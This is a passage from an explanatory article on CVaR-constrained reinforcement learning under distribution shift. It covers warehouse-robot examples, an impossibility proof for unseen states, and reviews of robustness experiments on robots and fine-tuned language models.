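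Estimates for whole episodes are also very unstable, a known problem when predicting how one policy would perform from episodes recorded under another. In one example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the ratio between two policies rises from 2.8 over 4 steps to 5.8 billion over 64. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids this by comparing how often each state and action occurs instead of comparing whole episodes. These frequencies are enough to predict the mean cost but not CVaR, which also depends on whether the costly steps are spread over many episodes or concentrated in a few.

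Sometimes the ratio has no upper limit. For example, if errors in the robot's steering follow a normal distribution and a slightly sloping floor shifts its mean to the left, the density ratio grows without limit as errors to the left get larger. The ratio also has no finite limit if some deployment episodes have zero probability in training. Kong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) that some common measures of the difference between environments are ill-defined in that case. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far apart the next states are. This distance stays finite, but it can't replace κ in the guarantees above.

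Those guarantees hold even without a limit on the ratio for every episode, as long as costs above any given level are at most κ times as frequent in deployment as in training. A real robot never follows the same path as a simulated one, but the difference matters only if it changes the cost. A developer might argue from experience with earlier robots that accidents are never more than four times as frequent in real warehouses as in the simulator. But checking this for a new robot requires data on its costs in deployment, and with enough of that data the developer could estimate the deployment CVaR directly. The dual form is therefore most useful before deployment, as a way to choose α with a margin for error.

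### Training on the worst episodes

The dual form also suggests a way to train, which is to let the policy practise on the adversary's version of the environment. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this for total reward, so the worst episodes are those with the lowest reward. Their method has no separate cost or budget. It repeats four steps:

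1. Run the policy in the simulator and store the results.
2. Train a diffusion model on them. This is a network that generates sequences of states and actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Train a second network to predict the total reward of a sequence.
3. Generate new sequences, shifting each noise-removal step towards lower predicted reward.
4. Improve the policy on the generated sequences.

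Foffano and colleagues try to keep the density ratio within 1/α by allowing each of the N noise-removal steps a factor of (1/α)^(1/N). But their proof bounds each step's ratio only at the centre of the shifted distribution. The steps use normal distributions, so the ratio has no upper limit, just as with the sloping floor. With the largest allowed shifts, the product of the ratios over all N steps exceeds 1/α in half of the generated samples. The ratio for the finished sequence may be smaller, because it averages over all the ways of reaching that sequence, but the proof doesn't bound it.

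The shifts do limit the average logarithm of the ratio (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) to ln(1/α). Hau and colleagues use the same limit to define entropic value-at-risk, a more cautious measure than CVaR. The method therefore has a sound justification, though for a slightly different set of shifts. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) also limits this divergence rather than the maximum ratio.

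Also unlike in the theory, each generated sequence has only ten steps, so the budget of 1/α applies to ten steps at a time rather than to a whole episode.

Foffano and colleagues trained policies on five simulated control tasks, such as hopping and walking, with fixed physics. They then changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength and measured the average reward. In most tests, their method matched or outperformed the six others they compared it with, including CVaR-PPO. The most informative comparison is with PolyGRAD, the method they built on. It also uses a diffusion model, but without the shift towards low reward. On the hopping task, PolyGRAD earned slightly more reward with unchanged physics (3,347 against 3,280) but was less robust to changes.

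Some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart in a balancing task, still reduced the method's reward substantially. Foffano and colleagues suggest this is because the generated sequences remain plausible under the original physics. When they gave twice as much data to the competing methods that don't learn a model of the environment, one that trains against worst-case physical parameters did better than theirs on the walking task. Their method also took almost four days to train, while most of the others took about half an hour. The tests measured average reward, so they don't show how often a policy would cause harm.

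The dual form can't fully explain these results. The simulator's physics is deterministic, so a heavier robot that takes the same action in the same state moves to a different next state, which had zero probability in training. The density ratio between whole episodes is therefore unbounded.

Chow and colleagues' own experiment has the same feature. They trained two policies to cross a grid with 80 obstacles, one to minimise the mean cost and the other to minimise CVaR at α = 0.11. They tested both on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. In 400 runs, the first policy failed more than 120 times and the second only 5 times, and the second policy's successful runs cost just 4% more on average. Some obstacles moved into cells that had been free in training, where a crash had been impossible. The second policy probably failed less often because a policy trained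 to avoid rare crashes keeps further from obstacles, which also helps when the map is slightly wrong.

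## Why is there no guarantee at states that training never produces?

The dual form of CVaR only covers changes in how often training episodes occur, so it doesn't guarantee the good results that Chow and colleagues' cautious policy had on altered maps. If the warehouse robot's simulator had no ramps, the guarantee doesn't cover an episode with a ramp, however strict the constraint was.

### Multiplying a probability of zero

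At α = 0.05, the constraint covers deployment distributions that make training episodes up to 20 times as frequent. But an episode with a ramp has probability zero in training, and multiplying zero by 20 gives zero. A smaller α allows a larger factor, but the product is still zero. The adversary that Chow and colleagues describe also can't create a transition that is impossible in the simulator, because it only multiplies transition probabilities.

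Even as α approaches zero, the constraint limits only the largest cost that is possible in training, which is 50 for the example robot.

The constraint also does not show when deployment goes beyond what it covers. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which tests a CVaR constraint on quadrotors, notes that nobody observes the density ratio, so it is unknown whether the constraint covers even the shifts that occur during training.

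### A small share of new episodes

Suppose a share q of deployment episodes meets at least one new state, and the rest follow the training distribution P. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use the same kind of mixture for data that a classifier meets in use. Let F be failure, and let N(F) be its probability in episodes that meet new states. Then:

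Q(F) = (1 − q)P(F) + qN(F)

Since N(F) can be anything from 0 to 1:

(1 − q)P(F) ≤ Q(F) ≤ (1 − q)P(F) + q

More training episodes or a stricter constraint can change P(F), but the two limits always differ by q. If the robot topples a rack in 1% of training episodes and 2% of real episodes include a ramp, its failure probability at deployment is between 0.98% and 2.98%.

This may be acceptable for a moderate target. A constraint at α = 0.05 keeps the probability of exceeding the budget at or below 5% in training, and q = 0.02 raises that limit to 6.9% in deployment. For catastrophes, q makes up almost all of the limit. If the developer has given catastrophes a high enough cost to limit their probability to one in a million in training, the limit in deployment is still just over 2%. Lowering it to around one in a million would require evidence that new states occur in no more than about one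 episode in a million.

The expected cost has no upper limit at all unless something limits the cost of an episode with new states. Suppose the robot falls off the ramp in the 2% of episodes that include one, at a cost of 10,000 each:

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.9 | 200.9 |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 18 | 4,014 |
| Largest cost | 50 | 10,000 |

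The falls add 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 to the expected cost and change nothing in the training column.

Even if few steps lead to a new state, a large share of episodes can include one. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a new state, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes include at least one.

### Two environments with identical training data

The mixture bound doesn't rule out that a good algorithm could make N(F) small. But no algorithm can do this in every environment.

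Consider two warehouses, A and B, that are identical in every state that any policy visits during training. Both have a ramp, which the robot reaches in a share q of deployment episodes and never in training. On the ramp, it can brake or keep going. Braking is fatal in A and safe in B, while keeping going is safe in A and fatal in B. The proof has four steps:

1. The training data have the same distribution in A and B, because the warehouses are identical wherever training goes.
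2. The algorithm computes the policy from these data, so it produces the same policy in both. (If it uses random numbers, it produces each policy with the same probability in both.)
3. Let r be the probability that the trained policy brakes on the ramp. The probability of a fatal accident there is qr in A and q(1 − r) in B.
4. These two probabilities add up to q, so at least one of them is q/2 or more.

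With q = 0.02, the robot has a fatal accident on the ramp in at least 1% of episodes in either warehouse A or warehouse B. This holds for every learning algorithm, including those that enforce a CVaR constraint, and the policy's training CVaR is the same in both warehouses. A policy that chooses its action on the ramp at random, with equal probability, has a fatal accident there in exactly q/2 = 1% of episodes in both. A policy that always brakes has no accidents on the ramp in B, but in A it has one every time it reaches the ramp.

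The proof assumes that no policy reached the ramp during training, but the dual form fails to cover any state that the final policy never reaches, even if earlier policies did. For example, a robot may fall off a ledge a few times early in training and then learn to stay away. The constraint doesn't limit what happens if someone later pushes the robot back to the edge, though it may have learned how to recover.

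With more actions, the result can be worse. Suppose only one of k possible actions on the ramp is safe, and imagine k warehouses that differ in which action that is. The policy's probabilities for the k actions add up to 1, so at least one action has a probability of at most 1/k. In the warehouse where that action is the safe one, the robot has a fatal accident with probability at least q(1 − 1/k). With ten possible steering angles and q = 0.02, that is 1.8%. As k grows, the bound approaches q. A ramp that takes five steps to cross, with one safe action out of two at each step, is equivalent to k = 2⁵ = 32. If only one of the k actions is fatal, the same reasoning gives a bound of only q/k, so the result depends heavily on how many actions are fatal in the new states.

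*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for agents that keep learning during deployment. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that has tried neither can't tell them apart. Learning during deployment doesn't solve this, because the agent can't undo a wrong first choice.

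Knowing that a safe action exists doesn't help much either. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) studies learning from a fixed dataset. In its construction, one of two actions at a certain state earns the full reward, but neither appears in the data, so the learner can know how much reward is available there without knowing which action earns it.

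Data from the deployment site may not be enough for a guarantee if they show only the states. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that examples from deployment without the correct answers don't guarantee a classifier's success there unless the training and deployment distributions are similar. This holds even if the correct answer to each input never changes and some available classifier does well on both distributions. Similarly, photographs of a customer's ramps don't show whether the robot should brake on them.

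### Assumptions that could restore a guarantee

Robots often work well in conditions that differ from training, so the proof clearly doesn't describe every case. But a guarantee needs an extra assumption that changes the proof in some way:

| Assumption | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| Training covers every state that occurs in use | Makes q zero |
| The policy generalises correctly | Excludes the warehouse where its choice is fatal |
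| Risk changes gradually between similar states | Excludes one of the warehouses if the ramp is similar enough to familiar states |
| The robot can recognise new states | None, unless it also knows a safe response |
| A known default action is safe | Adds an action that is safe in both warehouses |
| Accidents at new states have a limited cost | Allows the accident but limits its cost |

None of these assumptions follows from the CVaR constraint, since the same policy satisfies it in training for both A and B.

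*Learning to be Safe* (2020) proves that a critic can keep a policy safe on a new task, but the proof explicitly assumes that the earlier training data covers all states and actions met later. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) points out that meeting every state in training can be infeasible in complex environments.

A policy can generalise to new states if it has learned a rule that also holds there. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes a result in which training data are enough, with no limit on the density ratio, if the true relationship has a known form with unknown parameters. For example, if a robot's stopping distance is proportional to the square of its speed, tests at up to 2 metres per second are enough to predict the distance at 3. But if the tyres start to slip at 2.5, the prediction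 will be wrong, and the tests can't reveal this because they stop at 2.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows that, in many cases, linear classifiers can generalise only if the features that determine the answer take values also found in training. By analogy, a robot trained among grey racks might cope with blue ones, but there is less reason to expect it to cope with a slope.

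Assuming that the true rule belongs to a small set does not provide a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider any set of three or more yes-or-no rules on an infinite list of inputs. Two of the rules must agree on infinitely many inputs. If training includes only inputs on which those two agree, no amount of data can distinguish them. For at least one of the two, if it is the true rule, the algorithm will be wrong elsewhere with probability at least one half. If every input has a nonzero chance of appearing in training, enough data can identify a good rule from any finite set.

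*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes a form of smoothness: copying the right action from a state at distance D adds at most LD to the risk of catastrophe, for some constant L. The warehouse proof then works only if the ramp is at least 1/L away from every state where the robot has learned the right action. A developer who relies on this assumption needs to know L at states without data, and there may be no finite L at a sharp ledge.

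Small risks can also add up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell construct a case in which an agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though a perfectly safe policy exists. They divide the possible inputs into many small regions and make a different action safe in each, so the agent has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. With L = 1 and 10,000 regions, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe with probability at most 1 in 20,000. But an agent that guesses wrongly in half the regions has about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps.

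A policy that recognises the ramp as new does so in both A and B, and it still has to choose an action. Recognition is also hard to guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it can be impossible to learn to recognise new states even when they never overlap with familiar ones, because any finite sample has gaps that could contain new states. The problem becomes solvable if new states are always more than a known distance from familiar ones. A detector that accepts only states within that distance of a recorded one never accepts a new state, and it raises fewer false alarms as the data grow. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also proves several impossibility results but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

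If stopping is safe in both warehouses, a robot that recognises the ramp can stop by default. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) uses a more general version of this idea, a set of states that the system can always stay inside by choosing the right action. If the algorithm can't find such an action in time, it takes one from a backup table. The guarantee applies only inside the set, and the designer has to know that the set is correct for the real system. For example, stopping may not be safe on a steep ramp, because the robot may roll backwards.

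**Limited harm.** If the robot is so light and slow that no accident can cost more than 50, accidents on ramps in 2% of episodes add at most 1 to the mean cost, compared with 200 in the earlier example. This limit comes from the robot's hardware and surroundings. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues observe that most theoretical guarantees for learning agents depend on a related assumption, that the agent can recover from any error. They consider this assumption unsuitable for high-stakes uses, where the alternatives are to know in advance what is safe or to get help from someone who knows.

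### How small errors lead to new states

The share q depends on the policy as well as on the warehouse. In imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's recorded actions, a small error can move a robot off the expert's path and into states with little training data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) and the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) both describe how the policy then makes more errors, which take the robot further from the path. If a deviation of 1 millimetre grows by 5% at each step, it exceeds 10 centimetres after 95 steps.

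*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when the expert and the copy are both smooth and deterministic, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that naturally dampen disturbances. As in the warehouse proof, the learner can't tell two systems apart, and copying the expert well in one makes the other unstable. The paper also shows that ordinary copying works well if the demonstrations are spread out enough to include states around the expert's usual path.

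A reinforcement learning policy usually trains on episodes it generates itself, so its errors in the simulator are already part of P and count towards CVaR. It can still leave the support of P if the real robot has a worn wheel that pulls to the left and the policy was never trained to correct for one.

Policies trained on a fixed dataset have less protection. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) warns that a policy fitted only to safe data can still reach states outside those data. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives an example from a simulated swimming task, where its procedure selected training data that were 14.5% unsafe, within its limit of 25%, but a policy trained to imitate those data had a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. This was the only task in the benchmark where data within the limit produced a policy that exceeded the budget.

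### Why nearby data matter more than exact support

A robot with continuous position and speed almost never returns to exactly the same state. So whether a state is in the support of P can be a poor guide to how much information the training data contain about it.

Suppose the robot drives all over a wide aisle in training but follows a painted line exactly in use. The line has no width, so the probability of being exactly on it in training is zero. The density ratio therefore doesn't exist, so the dual form gives no guarantee, even with plenty of data on both sides of the line. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) studies this kind of shift and finds that results based on density ratios don't apply to it.

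A state can also be inside the support of the training distribution and never appear in training. If steering errors in training follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, an error of 10 centimetres is inside the support. But the probability of an error at least that large is around 10⁻²³, so no realistic simulation would include one.

Two distributions can have the same support without a bounded density ratio, as in the sloping floor example. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that two normal distributions must be identical if their density ratio is bounded both above and away from zero. CVaR needs only an upper bound on the ratio of deployment density to training density, which is possible if training is more varied than deployment. If steering errors have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres in training and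 1 in deployment, and their mean shifts by 1 centimetre, the ratio for a single error never exceeds about 2.4.

Some statisticians instead compare how much probability the two distributions give to small regions around each state. As *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) explains, such comparisons can avoid the density ratio. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, measures how much of deployment falls where training data are sparse:

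T(γ) = E_Q[p(X)^(−γ)]

Here X is a state drawn from deployment, p is the density of training states, and a larger γ gives more weight to regions where training states are sparse. Let γ* be the value of γ above which T(γ) is infinite. For a function that changes at a limited rate in d dimensions, the mean squared prediction error shrinks roughly as n^(−s), where n is the number of training samples and s is the smaller of γ* and 2/(2 + d).

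If sparse regions aren't the limiting factor, halving the average prediction error takes about 4 times as many samples in 2 dimensions and 64 times as many in 10. If γ* is only 0.1, it takes about 1,000 times as many. These results assume smoothness and apply to average error, so they don't bound the probability of a catastrophe.

Nearby data also become harder to obtain as the robot observes more variables. If each of 50 independent sensor readings is within its training range 99% of the time, all 50 are within range in only 61% of states. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly notes that overlap between treated and untreated groups becomes less plausible with each added variable.

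## What happens when constrained policies are tested in new conditions?

The two-warehouse proof shows that a policy can satisfy its constraint in training and still fail on a ramp, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The ideal experiment would train a policy under a CVaR limit on cost, confirm that it meets the limit in training, and then measure the same CVaR in conditions that training didn't account for. Few published studies do all three. Most constrain something else or measure only average reward in the new conditions.

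### New levels with familiar rules

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on maps of 5 by 5 cells, each with one goal and one cell of lava. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava. Training and test maps came from the same random generator, and the agent had one attempt at each test map.

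Agents that performed perfectly on their training maps still walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 maps. Showing them the whole map from the start, instead of only nearby cells, helped them reach the goal more often but hardly changed how often they hit the lava. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10,000 training maps were enough for perfect results in similar grids.

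These agents had no cost constraint, but they would have satisfied any CVaR constraint on touching lava. If touching lava has a cost of 1, an agent that never touches it in training has a CVaR of 0 at every α.

These agents had no failures on 1,000 maps, but they had trained on those same maps, so the result doesn't bound their failure rate on new ones. If a policy had been fixed before the test, the same result would show with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 0.3% of maps. The agents' million training episodes contained only 1,000 different maps, each repeated about 1,000 times. A warehouse simulator with 50 floor plans has the same problem, however many episodes it runs.

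Averaging the predictions of nine separately trained networks made the agents safer. So did adding a classifier, trained on recorded catastrophes, that blocked actions it labeled dangerous and let the agent try its next choice. With more than 100 training maps, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than agents without it, possibly because the classifier raised too many false alarms.

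Averaging did not help significantly in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues did not test the classifier there. They suspect that the danger is harder to learn in CoinRun because the catastrophe is delayed. On the grid, it immediately follows the dangerous action, whereas in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after jumping and cannot change course in mid-air.

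When the five CoinRun agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement between their reward predictions still helped to predict whether a catastrophe would happen at the next step. It helped less for catastrophes up to ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. The agent is already in the air one step before it lands, so a warning at that point is useful only if someone else can prevent the fall.

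### Heavier robots and noisy sensors

CVaR-PPO, the algorithm by Ying and colleagues, constrains the CVaR of total reward instead of a separate cost. They trained ten policies for each simulated robot at its normal mass, then tested them at other masses. In separate tests, they added noise to the robot's observations, either random or calculated to mislead the policy.

The average reward of every algorithm fell as the mass moved further above or below normal. CVaR-PPO earned more than the other algorithms, most clearly on the swimming and hopping tasks. But it already led on those tasks without any disturbance, with 182 against 122 for ordinary PPO in swimming and 3,145 against 2,726 in hopping, so part of its lead is not due to robustness. An older CVaR-constrained algorithm lost little reward under disturbance, but its reward was low to begin with, at only 1,039 in hopping.

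Ying and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward a change in the environment can remove:

|J − J′| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · D · V

Here J and J′ are the expected total rewards before and after the change, and γ is the discount factor. D measures how much the next-state probabilities change, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. V is the gap in expected future reward between the best state and the worst.

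Unlike the guarantees based on a density ratio, this bound holds even when the change leads to states that were impossible before. But it is very weak in these tests. The simulator's physics is deterministic, so a heavier robot moves to a different next state and D is 1. At γ = 0.99, the bound then allows a loss of 198 times V.

The CVaR constraint doesn't limit V either. V depends on the worst of all states, including those that training never produced, whereas the constraint applies to total reward from the starting states. Ying and colleagues use the constraint as a practical substitute for limiting V. They report average reward in their tests, so the results don't show whether the worst episodes stayed within the limit under disturbance.

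Training for CVaR isn't always the most robust choice, even for shifts that the dual form covers. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) compares two ways to learn from 200 simulated cases which treatment to give each patient. One optimises CVaR directly, and the other models the whole distribution of outcomes. In one test, 30% of the random noise in training comes from a heavy-tailed distribution that is absent at deployment. The remaining noise is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as frequent as in training, which the dual form covers for any α up to 0.7. The rule trained for CVaR was still less stable than the other one. This is consistent with the dual form, which limits how bad a policy's mean outcome can become but doesn't rule out a better policy.

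### From walls to poles

Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies with a limit on the mean of a separate cost. A simulated robot with a depth camera had to travel down a cluttered hallway, and touching an obstacle added to the cost. The limit was 0.01 per step, or 10 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

In training, the obstacles were walls whose positions varied slightly between episodes. Knight and Achiam then replaced the walls with poles, or with simulated people who moved according to recordings of human motion. They used two robots, a simple one called Point and a four-legged one called Doggo. The table shows mean cost per episode with the new obstacles:

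| Robot and new obstacles | Trained only with walls | Trained with the new obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Point, people | 5.5 | 16 |
| Doggo, poles | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Doggo, people | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Three of the four transfers stayed within the limit of 10, and the Point robot did better among people than a robot trained among them. But among poles its mean cost was 1,000, which is 100 times the limit. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so it averaged a cost of at least 1 per step. Knight and Achiam note that a robot that has never encountered round objects can get stuck between poles.

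The Point robot had the same training before both tests, so no one could have predicted from its training cost that it would fail disastrously with stationary poles but not with moving people. Intuition wouldn't have helped much either, since Knight and Achiam considered the moving people an extremely difficult change.

The costs aren't fully comparable, because only the first touch of each person counts. If each counted touch adds 1 to the cost, a mean cost of 5.5 implies that the robot touched five or six people in an average episode and still met its limit.

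Knight and Achiam don't recommend using such a robot without further training, since they think direct transfer is unlikely to be robust. When they trained the Doggo robots further with the new obstacles, those robots accumulated much less cost than robots trained there from scratch. Knight and Achiam attribute this mostly to the similarity of the hallways. The robots also received the previous step's cost as an input and learned to step back after touching something. A real robot could do this only if it could sense the cost while in use.

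### What mean-cost results imply for CVaR

The Point robot's result with poles is a failure by either measure, since CVaR is never below the mean. But the three successful transfers don't show that the worst episodes stayed within 10, because a mean of 5.5 is compatible with a CVaR of up to 5.5/0.05 = 110 at α = 0.05.

It is harder to tell whether a policy trained under a CVaR constraint would also have failed. But when costs are non-negative, any policy with a mean training cost of at most αd satisfies the CVaR constraint with budget d, whatever algorithm produced it. If such a policy fails in new conditions, it is a counterexample to the claim that satisfying the constraint is enough for safety at deployment. With d = 10 and α = 0.05, the mean must be at most 0.5. The agents that never touched lava in training had a mean cost of zero, so they meet this condition for any budget.

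The inference is weaker for policies that only just met a limit on mean cost. These may include some of the ordinary constrained policies that failed as baselines in studies of RAMU and SPiDR, two robust training methods. A CVaR constraint might have produced more cautious policies, and such caution prevented most failures in Chow and colleagues' test on altered maps. But caution wouldn't make a robot avoid a pole that it doesn't recognise as an obstacle.

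### A CVaR constraint at every step

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, measured collisions under a CVaR constraint in new conditions, but their constraint acts while the robot moves and doesn't limit the cost of training episodes. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller goes through these steps:

1. Propose a movement for the robot.
2. Predict how the three nearest obstacles might move. Each has a 60% chance of continuing forward and a 20% chance of swerving to each side, with some random variation.
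3. For each obstacle and each type of motion, calculate how quickly the gap to the robot could shrink, and average over the worst fraction β of predictions.
4. Choose the movement closest to the proposed one for which none of these averages shrinks the gap too quickly for its size.

One version of the controller uses a fixed β and has no learned policy. In the adaptive version, a reinforcement learning policy proposes the movement and also chooses β and an extra safety margin for each obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained it in an area 12 metres square with 20 moving obstacles of radius 0.4 metres. They then tested it with 30 obstacles, and with obstacles of radius 0.5 metres. The table shows the share of 500 test runs that ended in a collision:

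| Controller | Training conditions | 30 obstacles | Larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed CVaR constraint | 45.4% | 59.6% | 52.8% |
| Learned policy without a constraint | 41.8% | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| Learned policy, CVaR constraint added afterwards | 35.0% | 51.8% | 41.8% |
| Adaptive CVaR constraint | 2.6% | 7.8% | 3.2% |

The fixed controller already collided in almost half of its runs with 20 obstacles, so the new conditions explain only a small part of the 59.6%. Wang and colleagues say that in dense crowds there may be no movement that satisfies the constraint, leaving such a controller no way to escape.

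With 30 obstacles, the adaptive controller's collisions tripled from 13 to 39 in 500 runs. With larger obstacles, they rose only to 16, an increase that could be due to chance.

The learned risk parameters explain only part of the adaptive controller's advantage, although Wang and colleagues attribute its robustness to them. When they kept the learned movements but fixed both β and the safety margin, the collision rate in training conditions was 14.4%. Adapting the risk parameters therefore accounts for about 12 of the 43 percentage points separating the fixed and adaptive controllers. Learning how to move probably accounts for most of the rest. They did not repeat this comparison in the new conditions.

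The adaptive robot was also slower. With 30 obstacles, its successful runs took 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.8 for the fixed controller, and 4% of all its runs timed out. The paper reports two different average times under training conditions, 6.9 and 14.4 seconds, for what appears to be the same policy.

A constraint that acts at every step has an advantage over one that acts only in training, because the controller recalculates it from the robot's current surroundings. The robot observes each obstacle's radius, so the calculation accounts for a larger obstacle immediately. But the simulator gave the controller the exact probabilities of the obstacles' movements, and these stayed the same in the new conditions. If real people swerved more often than those probabilities imply, the calculated CVaR would understate the risk, just as a training CVaR does when accidents are more frequent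 at deployment than in training.

The method comes with a proof of safety over a whole run, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful at the experiment's settings. The values of β for all the obstacles add up to 0.5 at each step, so the proven lower bound on the probability of avoiding a collision in a seven-second run is below one in a million. By the simpler of the paper's two formulas, guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of collision would require a total β of about 0.00014 at each step. The implementation also relaxes the constraint when no movement satisfies it. The proof therefore doesn't explain the low collision rates in the experiment.

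### Language models trained on their worst responses

The same ideas apply to a language model if an episode is a prompt and the model's response. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and GPT-2 to continue online comments without toxic language. Training starts with all responses and gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring ones, so CVaR is the objective and there is no budget.

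Chaudhary and colleagues tested the models on the most negative or toxic prompts from a random sample of 5,000 held-out prompts. For film reviews, GPT-2's average sentiment score on these prompts was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and −0.44 after training on the worst responses. The last two scores had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 across three training runs each, so the difference between them is uncertain. Each score is also an average over the responses to these prompts, which can hide a few very bad responses.

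The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. In one dataset, toxic comments made up 30% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples. This shift has a density ratio of about 1.7, well within the range the dual form covers at small α, so the test provides little evidence about how the policies behave on new kinds of prompts.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. They trained it at five values of α and tested it at four others. On a test of harmful responses at α = 0.2 (higher scores are safer), it scored 8.54. A model trained specifically for α = 0.2 scored 8.58, and one trained for α = 0.9 scored only 5.57. Focusing on the tail in training clearly improved the tail in testing, but the kinds of prompts were the same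 as in training and only the values of α were new.

The objective also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Like Zhang and Weng's average over starting states, this average can hide a small group of prompts that always lead to harmful responses.

Most of these scores come from learned models that rate each response, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. If such a model doesn't recognise a new kind of harm, the measured CVaR can look good while the actual harm is severe. A CVaR objective can also amplify rating errors. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an attacker who reverses some of the human judgements used in training. In their upper bound on the resulting loss, the attacker's contribution is proportional to 1/α, so it is 20 times larger at α = 0.05 than for a mean objective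 (α = 1).

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tests Safe-RLHF, a method that limits mean harm, on 200 unfamiliar prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Human raters judged only 57.0% of the responses safe. If an unsafe response has a cost of 1, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is also 1, the highest possible value, because the worst 5% of responses are all unsafe.

The same tests also varied the training objective and the harm-rating model separately, since either could have caused the unsafe responses. Replacing only the objective raised the share of safe responses to 67.5%, replacing only the harm-rating model raised it to 71.0%, and replacing both raised it to 91.5%. The comparison was not independent, because the replacement method's developers ran it, but it suggests that a CVaR constraint based on the original harm ratings would have fixed only part of the problem.

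## Can training be changed so that safety carries over to deployment?

A developer who expects the real warehouse to differ from the simulator can build that expectation into training. Robust methods do this with an ambiguity set, a stated set of environments in which the policy has to be safe:

maximise E[total reward] over policies, subject to C(M) ≤ d for every environment M in the set

Here C(M) is the mean cost, the CVaR or another chosen measure when the policy runs in environment M. Other methods add a penalty to cost wherever the simulator might be wrong. Both approaches rely on a judgement the developer makes in advance about the real warehouse. The two-warehouse proof also applies to both. If the set contained both warehouses, for every policy there would still be one warehouse where at least half of the episodes that reach the ramp include a fatal accident.

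The robust problem is hard to solve directly. Each time the policy changes, the algorithm has to search for the worst environment again, and the environment with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest reward. Practical methods therefore use approximations.

### Domain randomisation

The most common approach is domain randomisation, which trains one policy in many simulators whose physical parameters, such as friction and mass, are drawn at random. The constraint usually applies to the mean cost over all the simulators. Suppose 10% of the simulators have slippery floors, and the robot's mean cost is 100 in those and zero in the rest. The overall mean is 10, which is within a budget of 20, but if the real floor is slippery, the robot's mean cost at deployment will be 100.

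A CVaR constraint at α = 0.05 over the pooled episodes would rule this policy out, because more than 5% of those episodes come from the slippery simulators.

Averaging aside, domain randomisation can fail because the policy may use up its whole cost budget in simulation, which leaves no margin for error in the simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state with both high reward and high cost. In one version, the bolder action leads there with probability 55% in every simulator and 60% in reality, and the other action with probability 50% in every simulator and 55% in reality. If the budget allows exactly 55%, training picks the bolder action, which is over the budget in reality, and the same happens however small the simulators' error is.

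### How much margin is enough?

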